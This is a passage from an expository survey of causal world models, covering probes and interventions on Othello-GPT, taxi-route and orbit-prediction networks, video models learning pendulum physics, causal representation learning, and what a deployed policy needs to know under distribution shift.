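A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, and let the network finish its computation. They did this for 1,000 positions that can occur in a legal game and 1,000 that cannot. Compared with the legal moves on the edited board, the network's predictions had an average of 0.12 errors for the possible positions and 0.06 for the impossible ones. If the edits had had no effect, the averages would have been 2.68 and 2.59. The network therefore uses its representation of the board to predict moves.

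### Intervening on a network and intervening on the world

Editing an activation is an intervention in Pearl's sense, but on a variable inside the network. The relevant causal model describes the network's computation, in which the list of moves determines the activations and the activations determine the prediction. An edit can show that a representation has a causal role in that computation, but not that the network holds a correct causal model of the world.

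A representation can control a network's prediction and still encode a confounded relationship. A network trained on the hospital records without severity would need some activation that tracks whether a patient received the drug. Switching that activation from "no drug" to "drug" would lower the predicted recovery rate from 0.75 to 0.54, which would prove that the network uses it. But the drug actually raises recovery by 15 percentage points.

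Othello doesn't have this problem, because the list of moves completely determines the board and no hidden factor affects which moves are legal. The impossible positions also make the test stronger than held-out prediction, since the network still predicted the right moves for boards that could arise only if somebody flipped a disc against the rules. However, the researchers had to make this change inside the network, because a list of moves cannot describe it.

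What the network learns also depends on the games it is trained on. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared Othello-GPT, trained on random play, with a version trained on championship games. Both produced legal games every time when the researchers didn't interfere. When the researchers replaced 10% of the moves with other legal moves chosen at random, the random-play version still produced a legal game 97% of the time, but the championship version did so only 5% of the time. Strong players avoid most positions, so their games contain little information about those positions.

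### Good routes from an incoherent map

The main experiment in the same paper used taxi rides in Manhattan. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Vafa and colleagues turned each ride into a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east", and trained networks to predict the next direction. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under varying traffic, and a third from random walks through the city.

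All three networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and a probe could usually read the current intersection from the activations. The first network found the shortest route 97% of the time for new pairs of start and destination.

Predicting legal moves is weak evidence of a good world model, as Vafa and colleagues show with a simple game. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the grid, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. Telling two positions apart often requires looking many moves ahead.

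They therefore tested whether the networks treated equivalent routes alike. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, exactly the same directions can follow. The *compression score* in the table is the share of cases in which the network accepted the same continuations after both routes. The last four columns show how often the network completed a valid route when each turn it chose had some chance of being replaced by a random legal one.

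| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Compression score | No detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest in varying traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

A detour is an intervention on the action, because someone other than the network chooses the turn. Training sequences for the first network averaged about 40 tokens, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of routes would include at least one. The share of valid routes fell by nearly as much, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to make a route invalid. The training data contained only efficient routes, so it gave the network few examples of how to continue after an inefficient turn.

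Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map that best fitted the routes generated by the random-walk network. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. When they instead used correct routes with random errors added at the same rate as the network's errors, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one. Random errors on top of a correct map therefore don't fully explain the network's mistakes.

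These results are consistent with the theorem about agents with many goals. The taxi networks handled a huge number of destinations, but all their goals were of one kind. The theorem applies only to agents that choose well between long alternatives, including ones that involve deliberately poor routes.

### Orbits without gravity

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by gravity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the gravitational force. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions on new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

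They then trained the network a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives the strength of this force as

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. If the network had already organised its knowledge around the quantities in this law, a small amount of new data should have been enough. Instead, its force predictions were poor. The researchers searched for the formula that best described them in five samples of solar systems and found a different one each time. One was

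F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

which doesn't even include the distance. When they gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law in every sample.

A second test used 100 small datasets, each with a different quantity computed from the planets' true state. After further training on each dataset, the network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones. Networks trained on Othello had a related weakness. When Vafa and colleagues trained them to draw the board, the networks often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. Predicting moves in training had required only enough information about the board to work out which moves were legal, much as a value-equivalent model needs to be right only about the values it computes.

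The orbit result leaves open whether such networks can learn Newton's law. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the original study encoded positions. That study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin an unrelated code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, which made distances, and therefore forces, hard to compute.

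Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to tolerate its own errors. They then varied how many past positions the network received as input.

| Past positions visible | R² for reading the force | R² for reading the ellipse's shape |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

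The network given 100 positions worked as Kepler did, fitting an ellipse and continuing the curve. The network given two positions computed something very close to Newton's force. The 100-position network predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise, so choosing between the networks by prediction error would have selected the one that did not compute the force.

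The difference would matter if a passing object pushed the planet into a new orbit. Most of the 100 visible positions would then belong to the old ellipse, while the two-position network would soon receive only positions from after the push. Neither network could predict the orbit correctly if the sun's mass changed, because that mass was the same in every training example. Liu and colleagues expect a network that has learned the mechanism to handle unfamiliar situations better, but they did not test this.

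### Video models and physical laws

In 2024, Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video models on simulated balls that moved steadily, collided or followed a curved path under gravity. The models were accurate for speeds and sizes within the training range but failed outside it, and neither larger models nor more data solved the problem. The models seemed to copy the most similar training example instead of applying a general law, giving priority to matching colour, then size, speed and shape.

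In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained better results from six large models that other developers had trained on general video. They trained each model further on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The training objective rewarded matching the videos and included no physical law. None of the models could produce a normal swing before this training.

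In the strongest test, the researchers halved, switched or stopped the earthquake's shaking after six seconds and compared the change in the lamp's motion with the correct change. No training video contained such an edit. Wan, the most accurate model overall, followed 60 of the 63 edits, four others followed between 53 and 63, and SANA, the weakest, followed 27.

The models also learned an effect that was almost absent from the data. A pendulum takes longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one, about 7% longer at 60 degrees than at 10. This effect made up only 0.74% of the motion in the training videos, measured by squared displacement. Five of the six models reproduced it after seeing two seconds of real motion. Given only a single picture of a lamp held at 60 degrees, Wan usually reproduced it, but two other models left the lamp hanging motionless in mid-air. Those two models got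 the timing right after seeing the lamp move, so they had learned the law but failed to work out the lamp's starting state from the picture. A test that used only single pictures would not have shown that they had learned the law.

A pendulum's length determines how fast it swings, so the swings Wan generated could be checked directly against the lamps' lengths. The training lamps had effective lengths between 0.81 and 1.51 metres. On lamps of 0.70 and 1.76 metres, outside that range, the swings implied lengths that were typically off by at most 6.3%. The nearest training lengths were 14–17% away, so Wan wasn't simply copying the nearest example.

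Two comparison networks, trained on the same videos but without Wan's earlier training on general video, had about half of Wan's prediction error on cases held out for checking. But their implied lengths extended beyond the training range in the correct direction in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, compared with all 36 for Wan. When a scene contained three lamps, they merged them into one in the middle, where the lamp had been in every training video. The networks with lower held-out error therefore did worse on unfamiliar scenes, probably because Wan's earlier training had covered far more of the world.

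Another experiment separated two inputs that always agreed in training, like the driver's brake and the dashboard light. Each model received the lamp's length as a number and could also judge it from the image. When the researchers supplied a wrong number, the swing Wan produced barely changed, so Wan relied on the image. Tests on ordinary videos could not have shown which input Wan used, because the two inputs always agree there.

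The lamp experiment also replays the same case. The edited and original runs share their first six seconds, and the simulated pendulum has no randomness, so the correct response to the edit is also what would have happened in the original run with that edit. Because there is no noise to infer, the interventional and counterfactual answers are the same. Success in this experiment therefore does not show that a model could infer a patient's hidden noise and reuse it.

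General scenes are much harder. In *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested nine open video models, without further training, on 50 simulated chain reactions, in which one event sets off the next, as when a row of dominoes falls. The models received the first frame and a description of the scene. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between where things moved in the generated and simulated videos was 0.194, and only 0.043 when the timing also had to match.

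Exact timing is a strict standard, because one picture may be consistent with several futures. But describing the whole chain of events in the prompt raised the score to only 0.067, and also allowing the video to run faster or slower in places raised it to 0.104.

The next test compared 225 pairs of scenes that differed in one object, which was removed, moved, resized or given a different mass. Some pairs of generated videos were nearly identical even though the change should have mattered. In others, the video changed in the wrong way or altered motion that should have stayed the same. In a separate sample of 90 videos, 84% of the earliest failures were basic, such as an object that did not persist or an expected event that never happened. Most videos therefore went wrong before anything the models had learned about the later causal links could affect the result.

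Both studies used the same version of Wan. It was the best of the nine models at predicting motion in the chain reactions, but its timed overlap was only 0.080. After training on thousands of lamp videos, it followed nearly every edit to the earthquake. General video training seems to make a physical law easier to learn without teaching the model a version that works in every scene.

Video models also tend to generate what usually happens. Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming in Distribution*, collected 1,487 real videos of accidents and cut each one at the moment the accident became unavoidable. When the models continued the videos without a description of the danger, they tended to turn the scene back into a routine activity, so a stumbling child might keep running. Descriptions inferred from the earlier frames brought the continuations closer to what really happened, so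 the videos contained clues that the models did not fully use on their own.

Scores also depend heavily on how a benchmark tests physics. *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026) gives several leading models between 4.8 and 5 points out of 5 on a test for five types of physical violation, such as objects passing through each other. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) measures how well generated videos obey particular physical laws in 40 controlled tasks, and the best of its eight models scored 57.76 out of 100. A video can avoid visible mistakes and still get physical quantities wrong, and a policy that plans with the video may depend on those quantities.

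### What language models can learn from text

Zhu points out that predicting the next word trains a language model as a policy when the next words describe an action, and as a model of the environment's dynamics when they describe a result. If a report gives a patient's condition, then the doctor's treatment, then the outcome, predicting the treatment means imitating the doctor, and predicting the outcome means estimating what follows the treatment.

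Text is passive data for the model, which can't choose what the writers did. But writers often describe interventions, including randomised trials, and a model can learn the result of a trial by reading about it. Text therefore contains more causal information than a table of ordinary hospital records.

A trained system can also learn how to experiment. In 2023, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to imitate recordings of an expert who first intervened on the variables in an unfamiliar system to see what affected what, and then used the findings to reach a goal. The agents never experimented during training, but when they could act for themselves in testing, they discovered and used causal links that had never occurred in the training data. Language models could also pick up such strategies from a few worked examples with explanations.

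This works because the strategy stays the same even when the causal links change. The agent doesn't need to know in advance whether X affects Y if it has learned to change X and watch Y. The approach also avoids the self-delusion described earlier, as long as the expert starts without private knowledge of the links. But the agent has to be allowed to experiment, which a hospital might not permit.

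### The "causal parrots" objection

Matej Zečević and colleagues argued in 2023 that language models are at best "causal parrots", which repeat causal facts without being causal models themselves. Text contains many statements such as "altitude affects temperature", and a model that learns which of these statements go together can answer causal questions correctly by association alone. In their account, the causal relationship between altitude and temperature is a fact in a larger system that generates text, and the language model learns correlations among such facts. They also tested the models of the time and found that they were often unreliable even at repeating causal facts.

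The objection explains why a correct answer to a familiar question is weak evidence. A model that says smoking causes cancer may have worked this out from data or read it thousands of times. However, the causal hierarchy theorem doesn't imply that a language model can only repeat facts, because text contains experimental results and causal assumptions as well as observations. It is still unknown whether a model can combine them in cases nobody has written about.

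Older tests found large gaps between solving a problem and having a consistent picture of it. Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about how three people were seated. In 2024, GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated them as equivalent in only 21% of cases. Developers have replaced the models several times since then, so these scores are out of date. Zidan and colleagues still list causal reasoning as a weakness of language models, but the models they name, GPT-4 and o1, date from 2023 and 2024.

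Researchers could adapt the hospital example to test a current model without rewarding recall of facts about real drugs. They could give the disease, the drug and the two groups of patients invented names, supply the recovery rates and the doctors' rule, and ask what share would recover if everybody received the drug. The correct answer would still be 0.70, and an answer of 0.54 would show that the model had treated an intervention as an association.

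A correct answer would show that the model can apply a causal rule to new content when given the causal graph. To test whether it can discover the graph, researchers would have to withhold it and let the model choose experiments, as Lampinen and colleagues did. Researchers could check its causal model by intervening on a variable it had not yet changed.

A counterfactual version needs more care because the correct answer may be a range. For example, the probability that a severely ill patient whom the drug failed to cure would have recovered without it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6. A model that gives a single probability has added an assumption, and a benchmark that accepts only one number would mark the correct range as wrong.

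## How can a world model be trained to be causal, and what is gained?

Ordinary training sometimes produces a network that has learned the rules behind its data, and sometimes one that only predicts well, so some researchers build causal structure into the model. A system that receives raw input, such as camera images, has to learn both the variables that an intervention can act on and the mechanisms that link them. In the hospital example, the variables were already given, because the records had columns for severity, treatment and recovery. An image has only pixels, which are not suitable variables because brightening one pixel doesn't correspond to any change in the scene.

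Kori and Russo illustrate the task with a robot that faces a red block and a blue block. An encoder first turns the image into a list of objects with properties such as position and speed. A second step adds relations, such as the red block leaning on the blue one. The system can look for a causal graph only after both steps, because the graph's nodes have to be these properties and relations.

### Why a latent vector may contain no usable variables

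Suppose the red block is 2 cm from the edge of the table and the blue block is 6 cm from it. One network stores the two distances, (2, 6), and another stores their sum and difference, (8, −4). Because each pair can be computed from the other, both support equally accurate predictions, so prediction error gives no reason to prefer either.

Now an engineer raises the first number by 2 and holds the second fixed. In the first network, this moves the red block to 4 cm. In the second, the pair becomes (10, −4), which puts the red block at 3 cm and the blue block at 7 cm. Both blocks have moved, which no push on a single block does.

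The second network can still predict the effects of the robot's own pushes, because it receives each push as a separate input. But if something else changes, for example if somebody glues the red block to the table, the rules for both numbers have to change in the second network, while only one rule has to change in the first.

### Coarse variables and causal abstraction

Even a variable with a clear name can be too coarse. Suppose the hospital grades patients as severe when they have both an infection and a fever, and that only the infection affects recovery. One new medicine clears the infection and another lowers the fever, so either one turns every severe case into a mild one. But the first raises an untreated patient's chance of recovery from 0.3 to 0.8, while the second leaves it at 0.3. The intervention do(mild) therefore has no single result until somebody specifies how the grade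 changes.

Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines gave a well-known example of this ambiguity in 2004. Total cholesterol is largely the sum of two kinds, and they took one to be harmful and the other protective. The effect of raising the total depends on which kind rises.

A coarse model is a *causal abstraction* of a detailed one if intervening and then summarising gives the same answer as summarising and then intervening. Paul Rubenstein and colleagues proposed a condition of this form in 2017. Let τ be the summary, and let ω translate each detailed intervention i into a coarse one. Then

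τ(P_do(i)) = P_do(ω(i)) for every intervention i in a chosen set.

The left side is the distribution of the summary after the detailed intervention, and the right side is the coarse model's prediction. The severity grade satisfies the condition if the set of interventions contains only the medicine that clears the infection. It fails once the set includes the medicine that lowers the fever, and the hospital then has to record infection and fever separately. The right choice of variables therefore depends on which interventions the model has to handle.

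### Learning the variables from interventions

*Causal representation learning* is the attempt to recover causal variables from raw measurements. Comparing data from before and after an intervention can help. For example, suppose the positions of the two blocks vary independently around zero, each following a bell curve with variance 1. The system receives only two mixtures of them, m₁ = red + blue and m₂ = red − blue. Each mixture has variance 2 and the two are uncorrelated, so the data look the same in every direction and the system can't tell from them how the positions were mixed.

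Then somebody shakes the red block harder, which raises the variance of its position to 4. Both mixtures now have variance 5, and their covariance rises from 0 to 3. Every entry in the table of variances and covariances increases by 3, as happens when the hidden variable whose variance changed enters both mixtures equally. Subtracting m₂ from m₁ cancels that variable and leaves twice the blue block's position. The variance of this difference is 4 both before and after the change. Shaking the blue block instead would isolate the red one in the same way.

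The system has now recovered both positions, but not their scale or which variable belongs to which block. For example, it has 2 × blue instead of blue. The recovery also relied on somebody shaking one block at a time. If both blocks had moved four times as much, the data would still have looked the same in every direction.

In 2023, Chandler Squires and colleagues proved that one intervention on each hidden variable is enough to recover the variables and their causal graph, provided that the variables affect each other linearly and the observations are a linear mixture of them. If any variable lacks an intervention, different models can fit the data equally well. Data from several environments can replace deliberate interventions, as long as the environments differ in few enough mechanisms at a time.

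A simulator makes the comparison more direct, because it can restart from a saved state. *Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) runs the simulator twice from each saved state, once with an action and once with a reference action, and trains the model to predict the difference between the two futures. Additional loss terms specify which object the action directly affects, how the effect spreads and what must stay unchanged. On a synthetic system with one variable group per object, the model identified the directly affected object in 99.95% of test cases. A baseline that only encouraged the action to affect few variables assigned the action to an irrelevant group every time.

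Resani and Shi also tested whether the model recovered the links in a ring of objects that influence their neighbours. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a true link above a false one. Guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.975, and the alternative scored 0.624.

*Causal-JEPA* (2026) uses an easier substitute for interventions: it hides an object's trajectory from the network, which must infer it from the other objects. This encourages the network to learn how objects interact, but hiding an object changes only the network's input, not the world. In the earlier example of X and Y, a network could fill in a hidden Y from X equally well whichever mechanism linked them.

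### Learning sparse mechanisms

If the variables are already known, the remaining task is to find which of them affect which. In 2022, Zizhao Wang and colleagues developed a method that tests each possible arrow from a variable now to a variable at the next step. It compares how well a network predicts the later variable with and without the earlier one:

gain = the average of log P(x′ⱼ|x, a) − log P(x′ⱼ|x without xᵢ, a).

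Here x is the whole present state, a is the action, and x′ⱼ is variable j at the next step. If leaving out xᵢ barely worsens the prediction of x′ⱼ, the method deletes the arrow from xᵢ to x′ⱼ. It then drops every variable that the agent can't influence and that doesn't affect anything the agent can influence. The remaining state is smaller and can be used for many tasks.

A model that represents which causes affect which outcomes can predict combinations of causes that never occurred in training. Suppose there are ten switches, each controlling its own lamp, which gives 1,024 combinations of switch positions. A model that represents which switch controls which lamp only needs training data with each switch in both positions to predict the lamps for every combination. A model that lets every switch affect every lamp is not guaranteed to predict the combinations missing from its training data.

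The method takes the direction of each arrow from time, so it can't find arrows between variables in the same time step. It also needs data in which the variables vary separately. If two switches always move together, neither improves the prediction once the other is known, and the test would delete both arrows. If the state omits a common cause of two variables, the method can draw a false arrow between them.

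Object-based models get some of this structure from their design. They divide the scene into slots, one for each object, and apply the same learned rules to every slot or pair of slots. A collision rule learned from scenes with three blocks can then apply to a scene with five. But the network still has to learn which objects interact, and a slot may mix an object's position with its speed.

### What the data can determine

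No method recovers the variables exactly as an engineer would write them down. Kori and Russo collect results on how closely methods can recover each part of a causal world model, given each method's assumptions.

| Part of the model | Recoverable up to | What remains open in the robot's case |
|---|---|---|
| Latent vector | Any invertible linear mixing, plus a shift | Whether a number describes one block or both |
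| Latent vector, under stronger assumptions | Reordering, rescaling and shifting of its numbers | Names, units and zero points |
| Set of objects | The order of the slots | Which slot holds the red block |
| Properties of one object | Linear mixing within that object, plus a shift | Whether a number is position, speed or a blend |
| Causal graph, from observation alone | The Markov equivalence class | The direction of some arrows |

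Two graphs belong to the same *Markov equivalence class* if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same cases of two unconnected variables both pointing to a third. The graphs X → Y and Y → X are in the same class, which is why we can't tell them apart by observation.

Some of these ambiguities are harmless. Swapping the red and blue slots makes no difference if the model also swaps the actions that push them and the goals that mention them. If only the slots change places, a robot told to push the red block will push the blue one. Kori and Russo state that matching policies earn the same expected utility if every part of the model uses the same relabelling and the encoder loses no relevant information. Mixing information about two blocks in one number is more serious, because no relabelling makes that number correspond to a single block the robot can push.

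Results for separate components don't automatically combine into a guarantee for the policy. Kori and Russo's paper is conceptual and has no experiments.

### Adding a causal layer to an existing model

Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, tested whether a causal layer can improve models that other researchers had already designed. Training has three stages:

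1. Train the encoder and transition model for ordinary prediction.
2. Freeze both and train the causal layer, which rewrites the latent vector as a set of factors linked by a matrix A of arrow strengths.
3. Freeze the encoder and the layer, and retrain the transition model on rollouts of several steps.

The second stage penalises loops in the graph by adding

tr(exp(A∘A)) − d

to the training objective, where d is the number of factors and A∘A squares each entry of A. The exponential adds up the paths of every length through the graph, and the trace keeps those that return to where they started. The penalty is therefore zero exactly when the graph has no loops.

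Another term in the training objective pulls the factors towards the simulator's true state. Ding and colleagues prove that training recovers the true graph if this term fixes every factor exactly and optimisation is perfect. Under the first condition, the variables come from the simulator's labels. They also treat the best-fitting graph as unique in the proof, although their stated assumptions imply only that the true graph is among the best-fitting ones.

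They added the layer to eight models and tested each on four benchmarks. In the physics benchmark, three bodies attract one another by gravity, and an intervention shifts one of them. The model must then pick the correct next image from a set of candidates. The table shows the share of correct first choices, averaged over the eight models.

| Benchmark | Without the layer | With the layer | Models that improved | Models that got worse |
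|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 12.4% | 23.7% | 7 | 0 |
| Chemistry | 25.0% | 28.3% | 5 | 3 |
| 2D shapes | 45.3% | 48.2% | 4 | 4 |
| 3D cubes | 25.8% | 26.9% | 5 | 3 |

The paper's headline gain of 102.5% on physics is the average of the eight models' relative gains. Two of the models account for two-thirds of the total improvement in percentage points. Ordinary prediction sometimes became much worse. In chemistry, one model's accuracy at a single step fell from 99.5% to 16.0%.

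A further experiment casts doubt on how much the causal structure contributed. On the physics benchmark, one model scored 11.5% without the causal layer and 31.0% with the full method. It still scored 27.7% when Ding and colleagues bypassed the layer but kept the rest of the training. Most of this model's gain therefore came from something else, probably the way they trained the transition model. When they kept the layer but left out the true-state labels, accuracy on ordinary prediction dropped from 91% to 9%.

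### A new graph for each action

A fixed graph is awkward for a robot because its actions create and remove causal links. Pushing the red block into the blue one connects them, but lifting the red block doesn't. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proposes a model that generates a new graph for each candidate action. Following Pearl's three steps, the model infers the noise and hidden properties such as mass and friction, then keeps them fixed for every alternative action. Objects that neither the actual nor the alternative action affects keep their observed outcomes.

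The planner compares each new plan with the current one in the same imagined situations. It rejects a plan that would do worse too often, even if it does better on average. But as with the drug that might harm some patients, the recorded data don't determine how often a new plan would do worse.

Yang and colleagues prove this with two models. In the first, both actions produce the same outcome u. In the second, one action produces u and the other produces −u. If u follows a bell curve centred on zero, both models fit the same data, but switching actions changes the outcome only in the second.

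An added training term is meant to keep the inferred situation independent of the action. The model predicts an alternative outcome, infers the situation from it, and must then recover the original outcome. Both models above pass this check perfectly, so the check can't be used to distinguish them. The planner's estimates of harm therefore depend on the structure its designers chose, unless a simulator supplies pairs of outcomes with the same noise.

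Yang and colleagues plan to check those estimates against cloned simulator states and to compare the method with predictive, object-based and other causal models. The paper reports no results, so whether the method helps a robot is still unknown.

### Varied data without a graph

Causal methods often change the training data and the model at the same time. Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, separated the two. They recorded expert agents in three simulated coordination games, such as one where agents must open a red door and then a blue one. At each step, each agent acted at random with probability σ and otherwise followed the expert's policy.

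They inferred a causal graph from the recordings and used it as a mask that weakens a network's inputs according to the evidence for each causal link. They trained a comparison network on the same data without the graph. They trained 1,240 models in all.

As σ increased, the inferred graphs became more accurate. The models also predicted more accurately what would happen under a hostile policy unlike any in training, with errors up to about 100 times smaller in the navigation game. But σ was a confounder, since it improved both the graphs and the predictions. Among models trained with the same σ, graph accuracy made no difference to the predictions. When agents could see the full state, the network without a graph did equally well.

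The graph did help when agents saw only part of the state and when Ghosh and colleagues changed the layout of the environment, plausibly because the network then had less evidence about which inputs to ignore. But a deliberately corrupted graph was worse than none. When the door opened three steps after an agent pressed the switch, the method found none of the mechanism from histories too short to cover the delay, and about 60% of it from histories that were long enough.

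More demonstrations at the same σ made little difference. Ghosh and colleagues derive an error bound proportional to 1/√(Nσⁿ) for N samples and n agents. The σⁿ factor appears because the data have to include steps at which all the agents deviate together. With four agents, that happens at one step in 16 when σ = 0.5 and one step in 10,000 when σ = 0.1. The proof covers only small discrete environments, and in practice very high values of σ sometimes made transfer worse.

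The confounding in the experiment was also convenient, because each agent's hidden intentions affected the next state only through its actions, all of which were recorded. If the intentions had also affected the outcome directly, as severity does in the hospital, recording every action would not have been enough.

### Language-model agents with several tools

Software agents built on language models face a similar problem when they work with several connected services. In a shop's records, shipments may regularly follow payment updates, but if an agent changes a payment record itself, a shipment may not follow. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) proves a lower bound on the error of a model that learns such patterns from observation alone.

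The bound says that the model's expected squared error after an intervention is at least the squared difference between its prediction and the correct average. In the hospital without severity, the predictor gives 0.54 for the drug when the correct value is 0.70. The bound is 0.16², or about 0.026. Unavoidable variation between patients adds 0.21 to the total, but even unlimited records of the same kind would leave the 0.026. For linear systems with bell-curve noise, the bound becomes

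γ²‖Vμ‖²,

where μ is how far the action shifts the model's estimate of the hidden cause, and γ and V describe how strongly that cause affects the outcome.

The error then spreads to other services through the causal graph. If it passes through two links of strength 0.5, a quarter of it remains. If it also reaches the same service by a second path of equal and opposite strength, the two contributions cancel. The effect of the same confounding can therefore range from large to none, depending on the system.

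Song and Cai's method, CausalCompose, keeps a separate model for each service and looks for actions in one that repeatedly lead to changes in another. If each trial reveals a true link with probability at least p, the chance of missing any of E links after N trials per link is at most E × e^(−Np). For 20 links and p = 0.4, 15 trials per link bring that chance to at most 5%. If p is only 0.04 because the agent rarely takes the relevant action, the same bound requires 150 trials per link.

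This theorem covers missed links but not false ones, and the method accepts a link after a single successful trial. If 2% of trials matched by coincidence, a given false link would have a 26% chance of being accepted within 15 trials and a 95% chance within 150. CausalCompose checks the direction and timing of each response to keep such coincidences rare.

Song and Cai report the clearest improvements in structured tool use, where causal links directly determine which actions are valid. In dialogue and storytelling, causal knowledge helped when the agent received it in a form it could use when choosing an action. A language model can easily overlook a bare list of arrows such as "payment → shipment", because it still has to infer which arrow is relevant and how to act on it. CausalCompose can instead check an action's prerequisites, predict its effects, block it if necessary and verify the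 result.

### Could scale and varied data be enough?

Many machine learning researchers doubt that designers should build in any causal structure. In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that exploit more computation have repeatedly overtaken those that rely on built-in human knowledge. On this view, a large enough network trained on varied enough experience will learn whatever causal structure it needs.

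Richens and Everitt's theorem is compatible with this view, because it holds regardless of how the agent was trained. The results from Ghosh and colleagues support the view more directly, since most of the improvement came from randomising the actions. The video models that learned a pendulum's behaviour more reliably after training on general video also provide more direct support.

Neither more data of the same kind nor a larger network removes confounding. It helps to train on data in which the actions or mechanisms vary independently of the hidden causes. Internet video and text contain some of this variation, but nobody knows whether they contain enough for the interventions a given policy will face.

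The practical dispute is therefore over whether explicit structure helps more than it hurts. It may let a model learn from fewer interventions and handle combinations it has never seen, as with the ten switches, but it may also make the model worse if the variables or arrows are wrong. The question is empirical, and the comparisons so far don't settle it.

### A test at matched compute

Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, proposes an experiment to compare how well different kinds of world models predict the effects of interventions. Researchers would train three groups of models on recorded trajectories with the same amount of computation: ordinary predictive models, models with explicit objects or causal structure, and generative simulators. They would then test each model's predictions for interventions absent from training, including different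 actions, changes to objects or hidden parts of the state, and interventions with delayed effects. The scores would measure whether the model predicts the result correctly and whether it changes only what the intervention affects.

Kim states in advance that if ordinary models did as well as the structured ones on the unseen interventions, the case for explicitly building in objects or causes would be overstated. Kim expects instead that ordinary models would handle substitute actions that appeared in training but fail sharply on new objects and delayed effects, while structured models would degrade more slowly.

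No published study appears to have run this test as of December 2026. Ding and colleagues compared models with and without a causal layer, but the layer had its own training stages, which seem to have produced much of the gain. Ghosh and colleagues came closer by training both networks on the same data, but they used small networks in simple games.

A fair test would require equal training information as well as equal computation. Ding and colleagues' layer learned from the simulator's true state, and Resani and Shi's model learned from paired runs of the same situation. An ordinary network should receive the same state labels and paired runs. Otherwise, we would attribute gains from the extra information to the causal structure.

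## Which model does a policy need for safe deployment?

Training a causal model takes interventions, labels or assumptions that ordinary training doesn't require, so it matters which policies need one. Developers often need to know more to vouch for a policy than the policy itself needs to have learned. For example, a program can follow the rule "give the drug to severe patients and nobody else" without predicting anything, but the hospital can't vouch for the rule without knowing what the drug does for each group, which is interventional knowledge. Conversely, a program may have learned the correct causal model, but developers who only watch its behaviour can't distinguish it from a program whose model will fail when conditions change.

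### How a cost changes what a policy must know

The hospital example has so far left out the drug's price and side effects. Suppose that together they are as bad as losing 0.16 of a recovery for each patient treated. The drug raises the chance of recovery by 0.2 for severe patients and 0.1 for mild ones, so it is now worth giving only to severe patients.

A program that can't see severity has to make the same choice for everyone. If a share q of patients is severe, the average gain from treatment is

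0.2q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.1q,

which exceeds the cost when q is above 60%. In the original hospital, half of the patients are severe and the gain is 0.15, so the program should withhold the drug. In a second hospital, where 80% are severe, the gain is 0.18, so it should treat everyone.

The table shows how many recoveries each rule gains per 100 patients compared with treating nobody, after subtracting the cost. It assumes that doctors still treat 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones.

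| Rule | 50% of patients severe | 80% of patients severe |
|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everybody | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Doctors' usual practice | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Treat only severe patients | 2.0 | 3.2 |

A program that takes severity as an input can use the same rule in both hospitals, whatever the mix of patients. This relies on the drug working equally well in both places for patients with the same severity grade.

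If the drug costs nothing, treating everyone is again best for any mix, and a program can choose this policy without a causal model. The developers still need evidence that the drug helps, because it appears harmful in records that omit severity.

They don't have to settle every close decision, since ruling out large errors matters more. In the original hospital, the gain from treating everyone is only 0.01 below the cost. A coin-flip trial would need about 37,000 patients to reduce the standard error to half of that difference, but the wrong choice would lose only the equivalent of one recovery per 100 patients.

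### Four kinds of deployment

| Deployment | What the policy must have learned | What the developers must know | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged conditions | Good actions for the situations it will meet | Its average results and worst failures when it makes the decisions | Let it decide for a random sample of patients |
| Known shift | Which actions are best after that shift | The effects of its actions after the shift, from a trial or a causal Bayesian network | Test it under the shift |
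| Unknown shift | How to recognise the shift, or when to hand over | Which shifts are possible, and what it loses before it reacts | Introduce shifts without telling the policy, and count the losses |
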